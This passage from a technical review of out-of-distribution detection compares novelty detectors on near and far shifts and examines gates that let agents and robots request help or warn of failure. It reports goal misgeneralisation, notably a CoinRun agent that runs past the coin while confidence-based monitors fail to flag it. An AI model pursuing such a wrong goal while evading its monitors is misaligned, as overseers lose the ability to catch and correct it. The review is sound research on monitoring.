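| 16 random directions, covariance per class | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
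| 16 autoencoder directions, shared covariance | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| 16 autoencoder directions, covariance per class (PLUS) | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| 16 main directions of variation within the class | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |
| All directions, covariance per class | 80.52 | 75.58 | 79.11 |

Random directions don't help, so the choice of subspace matters. On ResNet-50, using a separate covariance for each class matters just as much, since a shared one gives almost no gain. The sparse autoencoder is less essential, because on both transformers the main directions of variation within each class do slightly better and are simpler to compute. The autoencoder's advantage is that it falls less far behind on the networks where it isn't best.

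Adding almost any working detector to a poor one should help, which inflates the count of 126 improvements. On Swin-T, for example, ASH starts below chance and gains 24 points. Shin and Kim checked for this by adding existing detectors in place of $u$. On ResNet-50, the average near gain was 4.8 points with $u$ and 1.9 with an existing detector. Adding $u$ to a pair of detectors improved near AUROC for all 714 pairs they tried. But adding an existing detector sometimes helped more. On MaxViT-T, a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, adding Mahalanobis++ worked at least as well as adding $u$ for eight of 17 detectors.

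The best settings for near and far shifts also differ. Shin and Kim varied the weight of $u$, with Mahalanobis++ as the existing detector. Far AUROC usually peaked at a weight of about 0.25 and then fell. Near AUROC kept rising until the weight reached about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and beyond that on ResNet-50. The best dictionary size for $u$ also differed between near and far shifts on six of the seven networks.

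### Adding confidence to what the classifier ignores

CORE, the method of Yang, Kim and Bahk, combines the energy score with a second score based on the part of the features that does not affect the predicted class's logit. It splits the features into a component along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder $h_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Familiar images of one class tend to have remainders that point in a similar direction, so the second score is the cosine between an input's remainder and the average remainder direction for its predicted class. CORE standardises both scores on familiar data and adds them with equal weight.

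On Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-T, CORE beats energy on all eight novel datasets, with gains of 4.0 points on SSB-hard, 6.5 on NINCO and 9.6 on Textures. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, CORE trails energy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on TinyImageNet, which are near shifts, but leads by 6.0 on house numbers and 5.7 on Textures, which are far shifts. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that when novel classes are very similar to familiar ones, the remainders of both can point in the same directions.

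They describe the sum as flagging an input if either signal is unusual, which is only roughly true because a very ordinary value of one signal can cancel an unusual value of the other. For example, standardised novelty scores of 3 and −2 sum to only 1. Addition still had a higher average AUROC than the two alternatives they tried, at 84.9% compared with 83.8% and 82.7% over five combinations of network and training data.

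Other recent methods choose the weights differently. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) scores each pixel of an image, with a weight of 0.6 on a score based on the features' main directions and 0.4 on energy. *TriScore* (2026) combines energy with two measures of how stable a prediction is, and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the current input. It sets its parameters using only familiar data. Varying the weights by input could reduce how much a strong signal is diluted by a weak one, such as $u$ on Textures.

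In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) add scores from two versions of CLIP, the original and one adapted to the familiar classes. The total includes similarities between each version's image features and the other version's text features. A novel image that only the adapted version scores as familiar therefore gets a lower total than one that both versions score as familiar. The researchers report better results than other CLIP-based detectors on both near and far datasets.

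### Tuning without novel samples

Many detectors have settings, and the data used to choose them can favour near or far shifts. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose using only the training set to choose them. They remove some classes, train a new network on the rest and treat the removed classes as novel. After repeating this with different random choices, they select the detector settings with the best average AUROC and apply them to the original network. For ImageNet-1K, they removed between 50 and 300 classes at a time. The method requires training many extra networks.

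The removed classes come from the same collection as the remaining ones, so they are a near shift. The ResNet-50 results show how much this matters for PLF, a detector that passes each activation through a curve with seven adjustable settings.

| Data used to tune PLF | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise images | 71.24 | 93.38 |
| Removed training classes | 78.08 | 91.90 |
| OpenImage-O, as in OpenOOD v1.5 | 76.82 | 95.27 |

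Tuning a detector on removed classes instead of noise raises its score by 6.8 points on near shifts and lowers it by 1.5 on far ones. The formula and the network stay the same, so changing the settings alone can reverse detectors' ranks.

Mondal and colleagues describe their results as generally comparable with those from OpenOOD's tuning. On ImageNet-1K, however, all five detectors they tested scored 0.3 to 3.4 points lower on far shifts, while four scored higher on near shifts, mostly by less than half a point. Part of the loss on far shifts arises because OpenOOD tunes on images from one of its far test datasets, which gives it an advantage there.

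The tuning data can also change which of two detectors performs better. With OpenOOD's tuning, PLF trails VRA, a similar detector with three settings, by 0.9 points on near shifts and leads it by 0.4 on far shifts. After tuning on removed classes, PLF leads by 2.8 points on near shifts, and the two are practically tied on far shifts.

### Whether every repair has a cost

Wang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no repair can improve detection on every possible kind of novel input. Suppose the original detector gives input $y$ a higher novelty score than input $x$, and the repaired detector does not. If every familiar input were $x$ and every novel input were $y$, the original AUROC would be 100% and the repaired one at most 50%. A repair can avoid this only by keeping the order of every pair, and then it never changes the AUROC.

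The theorem applies to every method above, including PLUS, since adding a second score changes the order of some inputs. But it allows any distribution of familiar and novel data, however unrealistic, so it does not imply a trade-off between the near and far datasets that researchers use.

Wang and Xiao also show how to account for any change in AUROC. Ignoring ties, it equals the share of familiar-novel pairs that the repair corrects minus the share that it spoils:

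$$\Delta \mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(\text{corrected}) - \Pr(\text{spoiled})$$

This helps explain why PLUS makes strong detectors somewhat worse on far shifts. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ puts 6.7% of far pairs and 20.1% of near pairs in the wrong order. A signal that reorders both groups to a similar degree can therefore correct more pairs on near shifts and disrupt more correctly ordered pairs on far shifts.

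On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ starts with an even higher far AUROC of 95.1%, but PLUS still improves it on both near and far shifts. But good results on some novel data do not guarantee good results on other novel data. In Wang and Xiao's experiments, a rule that moved features toward the most similar familiar class raised AUROC on held-out validation data but lowered it on the benchmark datasets with the same settings.

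## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

A game-playing agent or a robot can use the same novelty scores as an image classifier because its network also turns inputs into features and then logits, though each logit typically belongs to an action instead of a class. Four recent projects use such scores to call for help, warn of failure or switch between controllers. The best score again varies by setting, but none of these projects tests whether detectors change rank between near and far shifts.

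The projects also differ in what the score has to detect. An agent may need to stop because its input is unfamiliar, because it is about to fail, or because it is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

### Unfamiliar inputs, coming failures and wrong goals

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. A robot that has only worked on white tables may do just as well on a blue one, much as the movie-review classifier did on Yelp. A robot can also drop a kind of dish it has handled many times. Even a perfect novelty detector would stop the robot unnecessarily at the blue table and fail to prevent it from dropping the dish.

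A wrong goal is harder to notice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation as pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions while remaining capable. Such an agent may act quickly, skilfully and with high confidence, so checking for hesitation or clumsiness may not reveal the problem.

Agents can also pursue wrong goals on familiar inputs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an agent meant to find a piece of cheese, which nearly always lies in the corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese lies elsewhere in one training maze out of 10,000. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01% of the available reward, so training hardly discourages this behaviour. A novelty detector may also fail to flag such a maze, since the training data contained one. The paper proves that training for the highest average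 reward can produce such wrong goals if the situations that expose them are rare enough. Training to minimise the worst-case shortfall is provably robust to this problem.

### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used it to test whether asking for help can protect against a wrong goal. They trained an agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for hitting a monster or running out of time. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels. In the test levels, the agent jumped over the coin and kept heading right.

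Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on levels with moved coins to serve as the supervisor. At each step, a rule decided whether the first agent acted alone or took the supervisor's action. They tested seven rules:

| Signal | The agent asks for help when |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Its most probable action has a low probability |
| Maximum logit | Its highest logit is low |
| Sampled probability | The action it has drawn at random from its probabilities has a low probability |
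| Sampled logit | The action it has drawn has a low logit |
| Entropy | Its probabilities are spread over many actions |
| Deep SVDD on images | The raw image looks unusual |
| Deep SVDD on features | The activations in its second-to-last layer look unusual |

The first two are MSP and maximum logit applied to actions. Deep SVDD trains a network $g$ to map familiar inputs close to a fixed centre $c$ and uses the distance $\lVert g(x) - c \rVert$ as the novelty score. When Deep SVDD takes the agent's features as input, it is a feature-distance score with a learned distance.

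Trinh and colleagues varied each rule's threshold rather than fixing a budget for help, and plotted the average reward over 1,000 levels against the share of steps on which the agent asked. One rule is better than another if the agent earns more reward with it while asking equally often. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much the supervisor's time is worth, which varies by application.

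### Asking too late

With each of the five rules based on action probabilities or logits, the agent earned more than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. These rules did about equally well. Deep SVDD was barely better than them when applied to images and clearly better when applied to features. However, asking at random, with the same probability at every step, beat all five rules and roughly tied with Deep SVDD.

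The action-based rules failed because they made the agent ask for help too late. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, and mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the far right. The scores were responding to something new, since the coin was at that wall during training and the agent had little or no experience of standing there without one.

Trinh and colleagues set their thresholds at percentiles of the training scores. A threshold that flagged 20% of training steps also flagged about 20% of test steps, and the same held at other percentiles, so the scores changed little overall. A detector that flags equal shares of familiar and new data at every threshold has an AUROC of 50%. The scores were evidently close to chance at telling test levels from training levels, though this is only a rough estimate because the supervisor's help affected which situations came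 up in the test.

Random asking does better because it spreads the help over the whole level. If the agent spends ten steps near the coin and asks at random on 20% of steps, the chance that the supervisor acts there at least once is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A rule that asks for the same amount of help but only at the wall gives the supervisor no chance to act near the coin. Deep SVDD on features also asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

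### Features that leave out the coin

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two gates directly on the test levels, which a real deployment would not allow. One gate received the raw image, and the other received the first agent's features. Both did far better than every other rule and even beat the supervisor acting alone.

| Input to the trained gate | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
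|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The gate that used the raw image triggered requests for help only when the coin was present. The gate that used the features seemed unaffected by the coin and triggered requests near ledges instead. This works because the coin often lies on a ledge, and the supervisor knows where to land.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all. The agent could earn full reward in training by running right, so it had no need to recognise the coin. If so, the problem affects every score computed from the features or logits. Let $x$ be an image with a coin in the agent's path and $x'$ the same image without it. If the features ignore the coin, then for any score $s$,

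$$h(x) = h(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad s(h(x)) = s(h(x'))$$

The logits are computed from the features, so this applies to MSP, maximum logit and energy as well as Mahalanobis distance (MD), relative MD, KNN and ViM. Trinh and colleagues did not test MD or KNN, but neither could detect the moved coin from such features. The network that Li and colleagues trained without dogs had a similar problem, because its features for dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped.

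The evidence that the coin is missing from the features is indirect. A gate trained to earn reward may ignore the coin simply because ledges are an easier cue. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is in view. The experiment shows that a gate can perform excellently using features without any sign of the coin, but only if someone can train it in the new environment.

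The raw image contains the missing information, but Deep SVDD on images hardly helped. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because the coin covers too few pixels compared with backgrounds, ground colours and monsters. This resembles the noise problem that Ren and colleagues found in MD.

### A benchmark for requesting help

The same four researchers then built a larger test, first released as *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) and later published as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). YRC stands for "yield and request control", because the agent can also take control back from the expert. The first version reports results for 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In most of them, the test task is a larger or harder version of the training task. The robot arm faces new shapes and colours.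 CoinRun is one of the games, but its levels change from easy to hard, so the results do not repeat the experiment with the moved coin.

Unlike the CoinRun study, the benchmark penalizes help. Each step under the expert's control subtracts $\alpha \bar{R}$ from the agent's reward, where $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar{R}$ is 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that earns 10 points with the expert in control for 20 steps nets 8, while leaving all 50 steps to the expert nets 5. The final result combines the results at several values of $\alpha$ into an area under the curve.

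Danesh and colleagues also needed a way to set thresholds without access to the expert or the test environment. They trained a weakened copy of the agent, used the fully trained agent as the expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on training tasks. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead helped little in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions.

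No method won consistently. Even the most successful ones came first in only three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more elaborate methods in several. In three environments, some scores came close to a gate trained on the test environment:

| Environment | Change from training to test | Scores close to the trained gate |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Maze grows from 5×5 to 8×8 | Maximum logit |
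| LavaGap | Lava maze grows from size 5 to size 7 | Deep SVDD on features and action probabilities; gap between the two highest action probabilities |
| Climber | Easy to hard levels | Logit-based scores |

On the robot tasks, no score came close to matching the trained gates. The gap was smallest in packing boxes, where the weakest trained gate reached 0.83 and the best logit-based score reached 0.73.

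The first version also reports that logit-based scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, which gives little support for a general ranking of the two. Its description of the Deep SVDD rule is also inconsistent. In the main text, large distances count as novel, but in the appendix, the expert takes control when the novelty score is low. This may only be a mistake in the description, but it is another reason to treat the count of 10 with caution.

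In 15 of the 19 environments, the trained gates did better when their inputs included the raw observation than when they received only the agent's features or action probabilities, which is consistent with one result from CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone does not learn uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

### Warning of failure in robots

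In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well scores warn of failure in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state and produce movements. They used two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench, and a real robot arm that moved cubes or kitchen objects. For each simulated benchmark, they trained the failure detectors on runs from seven tasks and held out three unseen tasks. Each real-robot category had three seen tasks and one unseen task.

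Several of the scores are adapted from novelty detection, but they also use examples of failure. Park and colleagues stored features from successful and failed runs, then computed

$$s_t = d(h_t, \text{successes}) - d(h_t, \text{failures})$$

where $h_t$ is the robot's current feature vector and $d$ is either MD or the average cosine distance to the nearest neighbours. The score is high when the features lie far from past successes and close to past failures. Subtracting a second distance resembles relative Mahalanobis distance, but the comparison group here consists of failures instead of the whole training set.

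Cluster entropy works differently. At each step, the network proposes ten actions, an algorithm groups similar ones, and the score measures how evenly they are spread over the groups:

$$s_t = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of actions in group $k$. Ten similar actions give a score of 0, while a split of seven and three gives 0.61.

An alarm sounds when a score crosses a threshold that varies during a run. Park and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, aiming for false alarms on at most 15%, 20% or 25% of them, and averaged the three results. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%. It is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not.

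| Robot model and tasks | MD, seen / unseen | KNN, seen / unseen | Cluster entropy, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 67.0 / 51.3 | 75.8 / 63.9 | 55.2 / 57.0 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 78.8 / 63.4 | 58.0 / 62.3 | 54.8 / 73.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 63.7 / 61.1 | 53.5 / 70.4 | 62.9 / 52.6 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 68.3 / 68.1 | 67.4 / 65.8 | – |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 77.9 / 63.0 | 69.3 / 64.4 | – |

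The order of the detectors changes between seen and unseen tasks, but not always in the same way. On VLABench, MD leads KNN by 10.2 points on seen tasks and trails it by 9.3 on unseen ones. KNN also overtakes MD in the real kitchen, but by only 1.4 points on 40 runs of a single unseen task. MD stays ahead there on a metric that rewards early alarms. In both LIBERO-10 experiments, cluster entropy overtakes MD on unseen tasks. In the π0 experiment, the standard deviation of cluster entropy's score across three splits of the tasks is 15.8 points, so the change in order could easily be due to chance.

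The detectors' ranking also depends on the metric here. For π0 on unseen tasks, MD beats KNN by 1.1 points on balanced accuracy, but KNN beats MD by 18.6 points when accuracy weights successes and failures by how often they occur.

These changes of rank are not reversals between near and far shifts, because the score has to separate failed runs from successful ones, and an unseen task makes both unfamiliar. A perfect detector of new tasks would raise an alarm on every run of an unseen task, including the successful ones, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%. MD's 51.3% with OpenVLA is consistent with this problem, but it doesn't show whether MD raised too many alarms or too few.

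Confidence in individual actions was no better as a warning of failure. OpenVLA produces each movement as a series of symbols, and the average entropy of their probabilities scored 51.3% on seen tasks and 49.1% on unseen ones. The robot's uncertainty barely predicted whether it would fail, whereas classifiers tend to be less confident when they make mistakes.

Park and colleagues' own detector learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also pushes up the scores that follow the sharpest rise in a failed run, using that rise as an estimate of when the failure began. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the detector reached 83.4% with OpenVLA and 89.2% with π0. When it caught a failure on these tasks, the alarm came before the failure began, by an average of 1.9% of the run's length with OpenVLA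 and 5.2% with π0. On unseen VLABench tasks, however, it reached 71.3%, less than a point above KNN.

The same score can also help the robot choose better actions. When π0 generated several actions and carried out the one with the lowest failure score, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. Such a detector could learn to recognise a wrong goal, but only if the labelled runs include cases where that goal led to failure. In CoinRun's training levels, running right led to the coin, so the wrong goal produced no such cases.

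### Switching controllers in a particle accelerator

A gate can also switch between automatic controllers instead of calling a person. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses MD to choose between two controllers for 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. One is a reinforcement learning agent that acts quickly but is reliable only under conditions like those in training. The other uses extremum seeking, which adjusts the magnets according to measured beam quality. It needs no model of the accelerator and can adapt to changes, but it may be slow or get stuck at a poor solution.

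The switch works in four steps:

1. Record the beam's width and slope, horizontally and vertically, at 4,000 points along its path.
2. Compress these 16,000 numbers to a vector $z$ of three numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them.
3. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from the familiar profiles. Saxena and Scheinker model these as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each direction, so the squared distance is essentially $\lVert z \rVert^2$.
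4. Use the reinforcement learning agent if the result is at or below a threshold, and extremum seeking if it is above. Extremum seeking starts from the magnet settings that the agent recommends.

Saxena and Scheinker tested the score by gradually moving one magnet up to a metre from its training position. Familiar beam profiles mostly had Mahalanobis values of about 2 to 4. As the magnet moved, the values rose to about 5 or 6, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error also rose. Because the autoencoder learns to reproduce the beam measurements, its three numbers do not depend on which details the control agent needed for its reward. It could still lose small details, as any strong compression can.

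They leave tests of the complete system to future work, so it is unknown whether switching improves the beam. They also did not compare MD with other detectors as the switch. The separation may be weaker than it looks. If the reported values are squared distances, like those in the switching rule, about 17% of points from the assumed Gaussian would exceed 5 and 11% would exceed 6. A threshold in that range would often switch familiar beams to the slower controller. If the values are unsquared distances, only about one point in 65,000 would exceed 5. Real beam profiles may not follow that Gaussian closely, so the threshold should be based on measured distances.

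### What these tests compare

| Study | Scores compared | Change in conditions | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Five action-based scores and two versions of Deep SVDD | One kind: the coin moves | Wrong goal |
| Danesh and colleagues | Logit-based scores and Deep SVDD | One training-test pair in each of 19 environments | Need for an expert |
| Park and colleagues | MD, KNN, cluster entropy and others | Seen and unseen tasks | Coming failure |
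| Saxena and Scheinker | MD, with reconstruction error as a further indicator | A gradually moving magnet | Unfamiliar input |

Only the accelerator experiment changes the conditions gradually, and it does not rank detectors. The other three rank detectors but do not sort new conditions into near and far shifts. Park and colleagues come closest, with two levels of familiarity, but they aim to detect failure, and their distance scores use failed runs. Other studies of novelty detection in reinforcement learning include Saxena and Scheinker's MDX, which computes MD from a policy network's features to detect random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states.

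A direct test would expose one fixed, trained agent to increasingly unfamiliar conditions and compute every score from the same runs. In CoinRun, researchers could move the coin by different distances and, in other levels, add new obstacles or change the graphics. They would need to record separately whether each input was unfamiliar, whether the agent later failed, and whether it was still heading for the wall instead of the coin.

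## Choosing a detector for one gate

When different detectors do best on near and far novelties, the best one for a gate depends on how common each kind is, how much harm a miss does, and how many false stops the supervisor can handle. Published AUROCs are a starting point, but the best choice can change once the gate has a threshold, a weight for the harm from each kind of miss, or a second detector.

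### How common near shifts have to be

Suppose a share $q$ of the novel inputs an agent meets are near shifts and the rest are far ones. The random novel input in the definition of AUROC is then near with probability $q$ and far with probability $1-q$, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{mix}} = q\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{near}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{far}}$$

If detector A leads by $a$ points on near shifts and detector B leads by $b$ points on far ones, they tie when $qa = (1-q)b$. The break-even share is therefore

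$$q^* = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Zhang and colleagues found that, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, MSP leads ViM by 3.94 points on near shifts and trails it by 7.45 on far ones. The two tie when near shifts make up 7.45/(3.94 + 7.45), or about 65%, of novel inputs, and MSP is the better choice only above that share. MSP leads KNN by 4.92 points on near shifts and trails it by 4.95 on far ones, so those two tie at about 50%.

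These break-even shares depend on which detectors are compared. Replacing MSP with maximum logit lowers the share against ViM from 65% to 42%. On this network, ASH beats all of these detectors on both kinds of shift, so it would be the better choice for any mixture of the two. A break-even share is useful only for comparing detectors that no other candidate beats on both kinds of shift.

The near AUROC is an average of the scores on SSB-hard and NINCO, weighted equally. Pooling the images instead would give SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images, a weight of 89%. The near novelties an agent encounters will not follow either mixture.

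### Catch rates at one threshold

AUROC equals the average share of novel inputs caught over all false-stop rates from 0 to 100%. A gate that must stop no more than 5% of familiar inputs never operates in the other 95% of that range. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) also warns that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise evaluating detectors with little regard for the threshold, and propose a metric that penalises poor separation between familiar and novel scores. Someone building a gate, though, can compare catch rates directly at the threshold the gate will use.

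The following figures are invented. L is a logit-based score and D is a feature-distance score. Each has a threshold that stops 5% of familiar inputs.

| Detector | Near novelties caught | Far novelties caught |
|---|---|---|
| L | 40% | 50% |
| D | 25% | 80% |

The mixture formula also works for catch rates, as long as each detector uses the same threshold for near and far inputs. L leads by 15 points on near shifts and D by 30 on far ones, so they tie when two thirds (30/45) of novel inputs are near. At that share, both catch 43.3% of novel inputs.

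Misses may not be equally harmful. A robot might break an unfamiliar kind of dish but simply stand still when something covers its camera. If missing a near novelty costs $w$ times as much as missing a far one, the break-even share becomes

$$q^* = \frac{b}{wa+b}$$

With $w = 3$, this is 30/(45 + 30), or 40%. If missing a far novelty is three times as bad instead, $w$ is one third and the tie moves to 86%. The harm from false stops doesn't affect the comparison, because both detectors stop the same share of familiar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully explore cost-sensitive thresholds, so their rankings can't settle this part of the choice.

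### Stopping when either detector fires

A gate can also run both detectors and stop the agent when either one fires. To keep false stops within 5%, each detector gets a stricter threshold that stops 2.5% of familiar inputs. Suppose L then catches 30% of near and 40% of far novelties, and D catches 18% and 70%. If their misses are independent within each kind of shift, the gate catches

$$1 - 0.70 \times 0.82 \approx 43\% \text{ of near}, \qquad 1 - 0.60 \times 0.30 = 82\% \text{ of far}$$

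This beats both L and D at their original thresholds. But if one detector catches everything the other does, the gate catches only 30% of near and 70% of far novelties. It then ties with L and D when two thirds of the novel inputs are near, and at any other share either L or D alone catches more.

False stops can't exceed 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, however the two scores depend on each other. Dividing the budget this way is Bonferroni's method, one of several that *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lists for combining tests. If both detectors always stop the same familiar inputs, the total is only 2.5%, half the budget. Each could then return to its 5% threshold, and the gate would catch at least 40% of near and 80% of far novelties. It is therefore worth measuring the combined false stops on familiar inputs and adjusting both thresholds together.

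Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues developed a related rule for any number of scores in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). For each score, they compute a p-value, roughly the share of familiar calibration inputs that score at least as high as the new input. With two scores and a 5% budget, the rule stops an input if one p-value is at most 1.7% or both are at most 3.3%. These thresholds are then further corrected for the limited calibration data. They prefer this rule to adding the scores because the scores can cancel each other out.

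They tested the rule on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using 11 scores and a false-stop rate of 10%. The rule caught between 97.0% and 98.0% of novel inputs on each of four datasets, while the energy score alone caught between 73.2% and 81.2%. The test did not include CIFAR-100, the standard near shift for this classifier, so it provides little evidence about the trade-off between near and far shifts.

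Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) report the two separately in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. They tested pairs from a set of 28 detectors, combining each pair's outputs by majority vote. A tie counts as novel, so a pair flags an input when either detector does.

| Familiar data | Best single detector, near / far AUROC | Best voting pair, near / far AUROC |
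|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 / 93.3 | 90.3 / 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4 / 86.6 | 80.6 / 88.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.8 / 93.0 | 83.8 / 94.2 |

Pairs of detectors gained 1.2 to 3.4 points on far shifts and almost nothing on near ones, probably in part because detectors miss many of the same near novelties. If so, the independent case above is too optimistic. The results may overstate what a pair would gain at a single gate, because the best pair for near shifts may not be the best for far ones, and because Novello and colleagues chose the pairs using other images from the test datasets.

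Robot experiments show how many false alarms an either-fires rule can raise. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combined a novelty score with a measure of how uncertain the robot's actions were. With one constant threshold per score, the either-fires rule flagged 93% of failed runs but also 57% of successful ones. Requiring both scores to fire flagged 59% of failed runs and 13% of successful ones. Under the either-fires rule, each score apparently kept its full false-alarm limit instead of the two splitting a single limit. Many of the successful runs also took place under changed conditions, which those limits don't cover.

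In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) had better results with two detectors trained on failed and successful runs. One judges the current camera image, and the other predicts the consequences of the next actions. In all four simulated settings, sounding an alarm when either detector fired improved a score that rewards early warnings. In one setting, though, balanced accuracy was 78.5%, slightly below that of each detector alone. Running time also matters because a gate has to decide before the agent acts. In the *ReAP* tests, the robot's own network took 67 milliseconds per decision, while the method of Römer and colleagues took 225 milliseconds, including the network's time.

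### When nobody knows the mixture

The share of near shifts is usually unknown before deployment, so a cautious approach is to compare worst cases. A detector's catch rate on a mixture of near and far shifts lies between its near and far rates, so its worst case is the lower of the two. This is 40% for L and 25% for D, which favours L. For a gate that fires when either detector does, the worst case is 43% if the detectors' misses are independent and 30% if one detector catches everything the other does.

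Comparing the largest possible losses instead favors D. Choosing L loses 30 points relative to D if all novelties turn out to be far, while choosing D loses only 15 points relative to L if all turn out to be near. The worst-case catch rate is the better guide when the gate has to meet a minimum standard, and the largest loss is more useful for avoiding a choice that looks bad in hindsight.

A rough range for the near share $q$ may be enough. Each detector's catch rate is linear in $q$, so a detector that is better at both ends of the range is better throughout it. For example, if the range is 20% to 50%, D catches 69% of novel inputs at 20% and 52.5% at 50%, while L catches 48% and 45%, so D is better across the whole range.

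### False stops over a whole run

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so the share of runs a gate wrongly interrupts depends on both its false-stop rate per step and how its scores are related across steps. With a 5% false-stop rate per step, the gate would interrupt 99.4% of familiar 100-step runs if the scores were independent, and 5% if every step in a run got the same score. Real runs fall somewhere in between because successive camera images resemble each other. This dependence also makes repeated chances to catch a novelty less useful. Over five steps, a detector that catches 40% per step would catch 92% of lasting novelties if the scores were independent, but only 40% if they were identical.

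The simplest solution is to record the highest score in each familiar run and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This works however the steps depend on each other, but it needs enough runs. Even if the threshold is the highest score in $n$ calibration runs, a new familiar run has up to a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding it. Limiting this chance to 5% therefore requires at least 19 familiar runs, and limiting it to 2.5% for each of two detectors requires 39. Römer and colleagues had only 10 successful runs for each real-world task, too few to guarantee a limit below about 9%.

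Such a guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Park and colleagues state this assumption for their own run-level limit and point out that unseen tasks are not available when one sets the threshold.

Combining evidence across steps can reduce false alarms from brief fluctuations. Römer and colleagues flagged most successful runs when they used only the latest score. Summing scores over a short window greatly reduced these false alarms and added little delay. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the basic version raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds 1/0.05 = 20. The limit applies to the whole monitoring period, so checking at every step does not raise the probability of a false alarm above 5%.

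### Drifting thresholds and limited supervision

A threshold that stops 5% of familiar inputs today may stop more or fewer after a camera ages or the lighting changes. False stops are fairly easy to count because the supervisor sees every stopped input, but misses are harder to count because nobody looks at the inputs that pass. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method in which people label every flagged input and a small random share of the rest. If they check 2% of the inputs that pass, each novelty they find there represents about 50. The method then moves the threshold to keep the estimated share of missed novelties below a limit.

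This limits misses, which the paper calls false positives, but does not limit false stops. If novel inputs become harder to detect, the threshold has to become stricter, so the supervisor gets more calls. *ASAT* (2025) updates both the score and the threshold, but its guarantee assumes stable conditions and correct expert labels.

The supervisor may not have enough time for the original 5% budget. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and 1% of its inputs are novel, half of them near. L would wrongly stop 495 familiar inputs and catch 45 novel ones. Reviewing those 540 stops at two minutes each would take 18 hours. A supervisor with three hours could review only 90, so the gate would have to stop fewer than 1% of familiar inputs. The catch rates at 5% don't show which detector is better at that stricter threshold.

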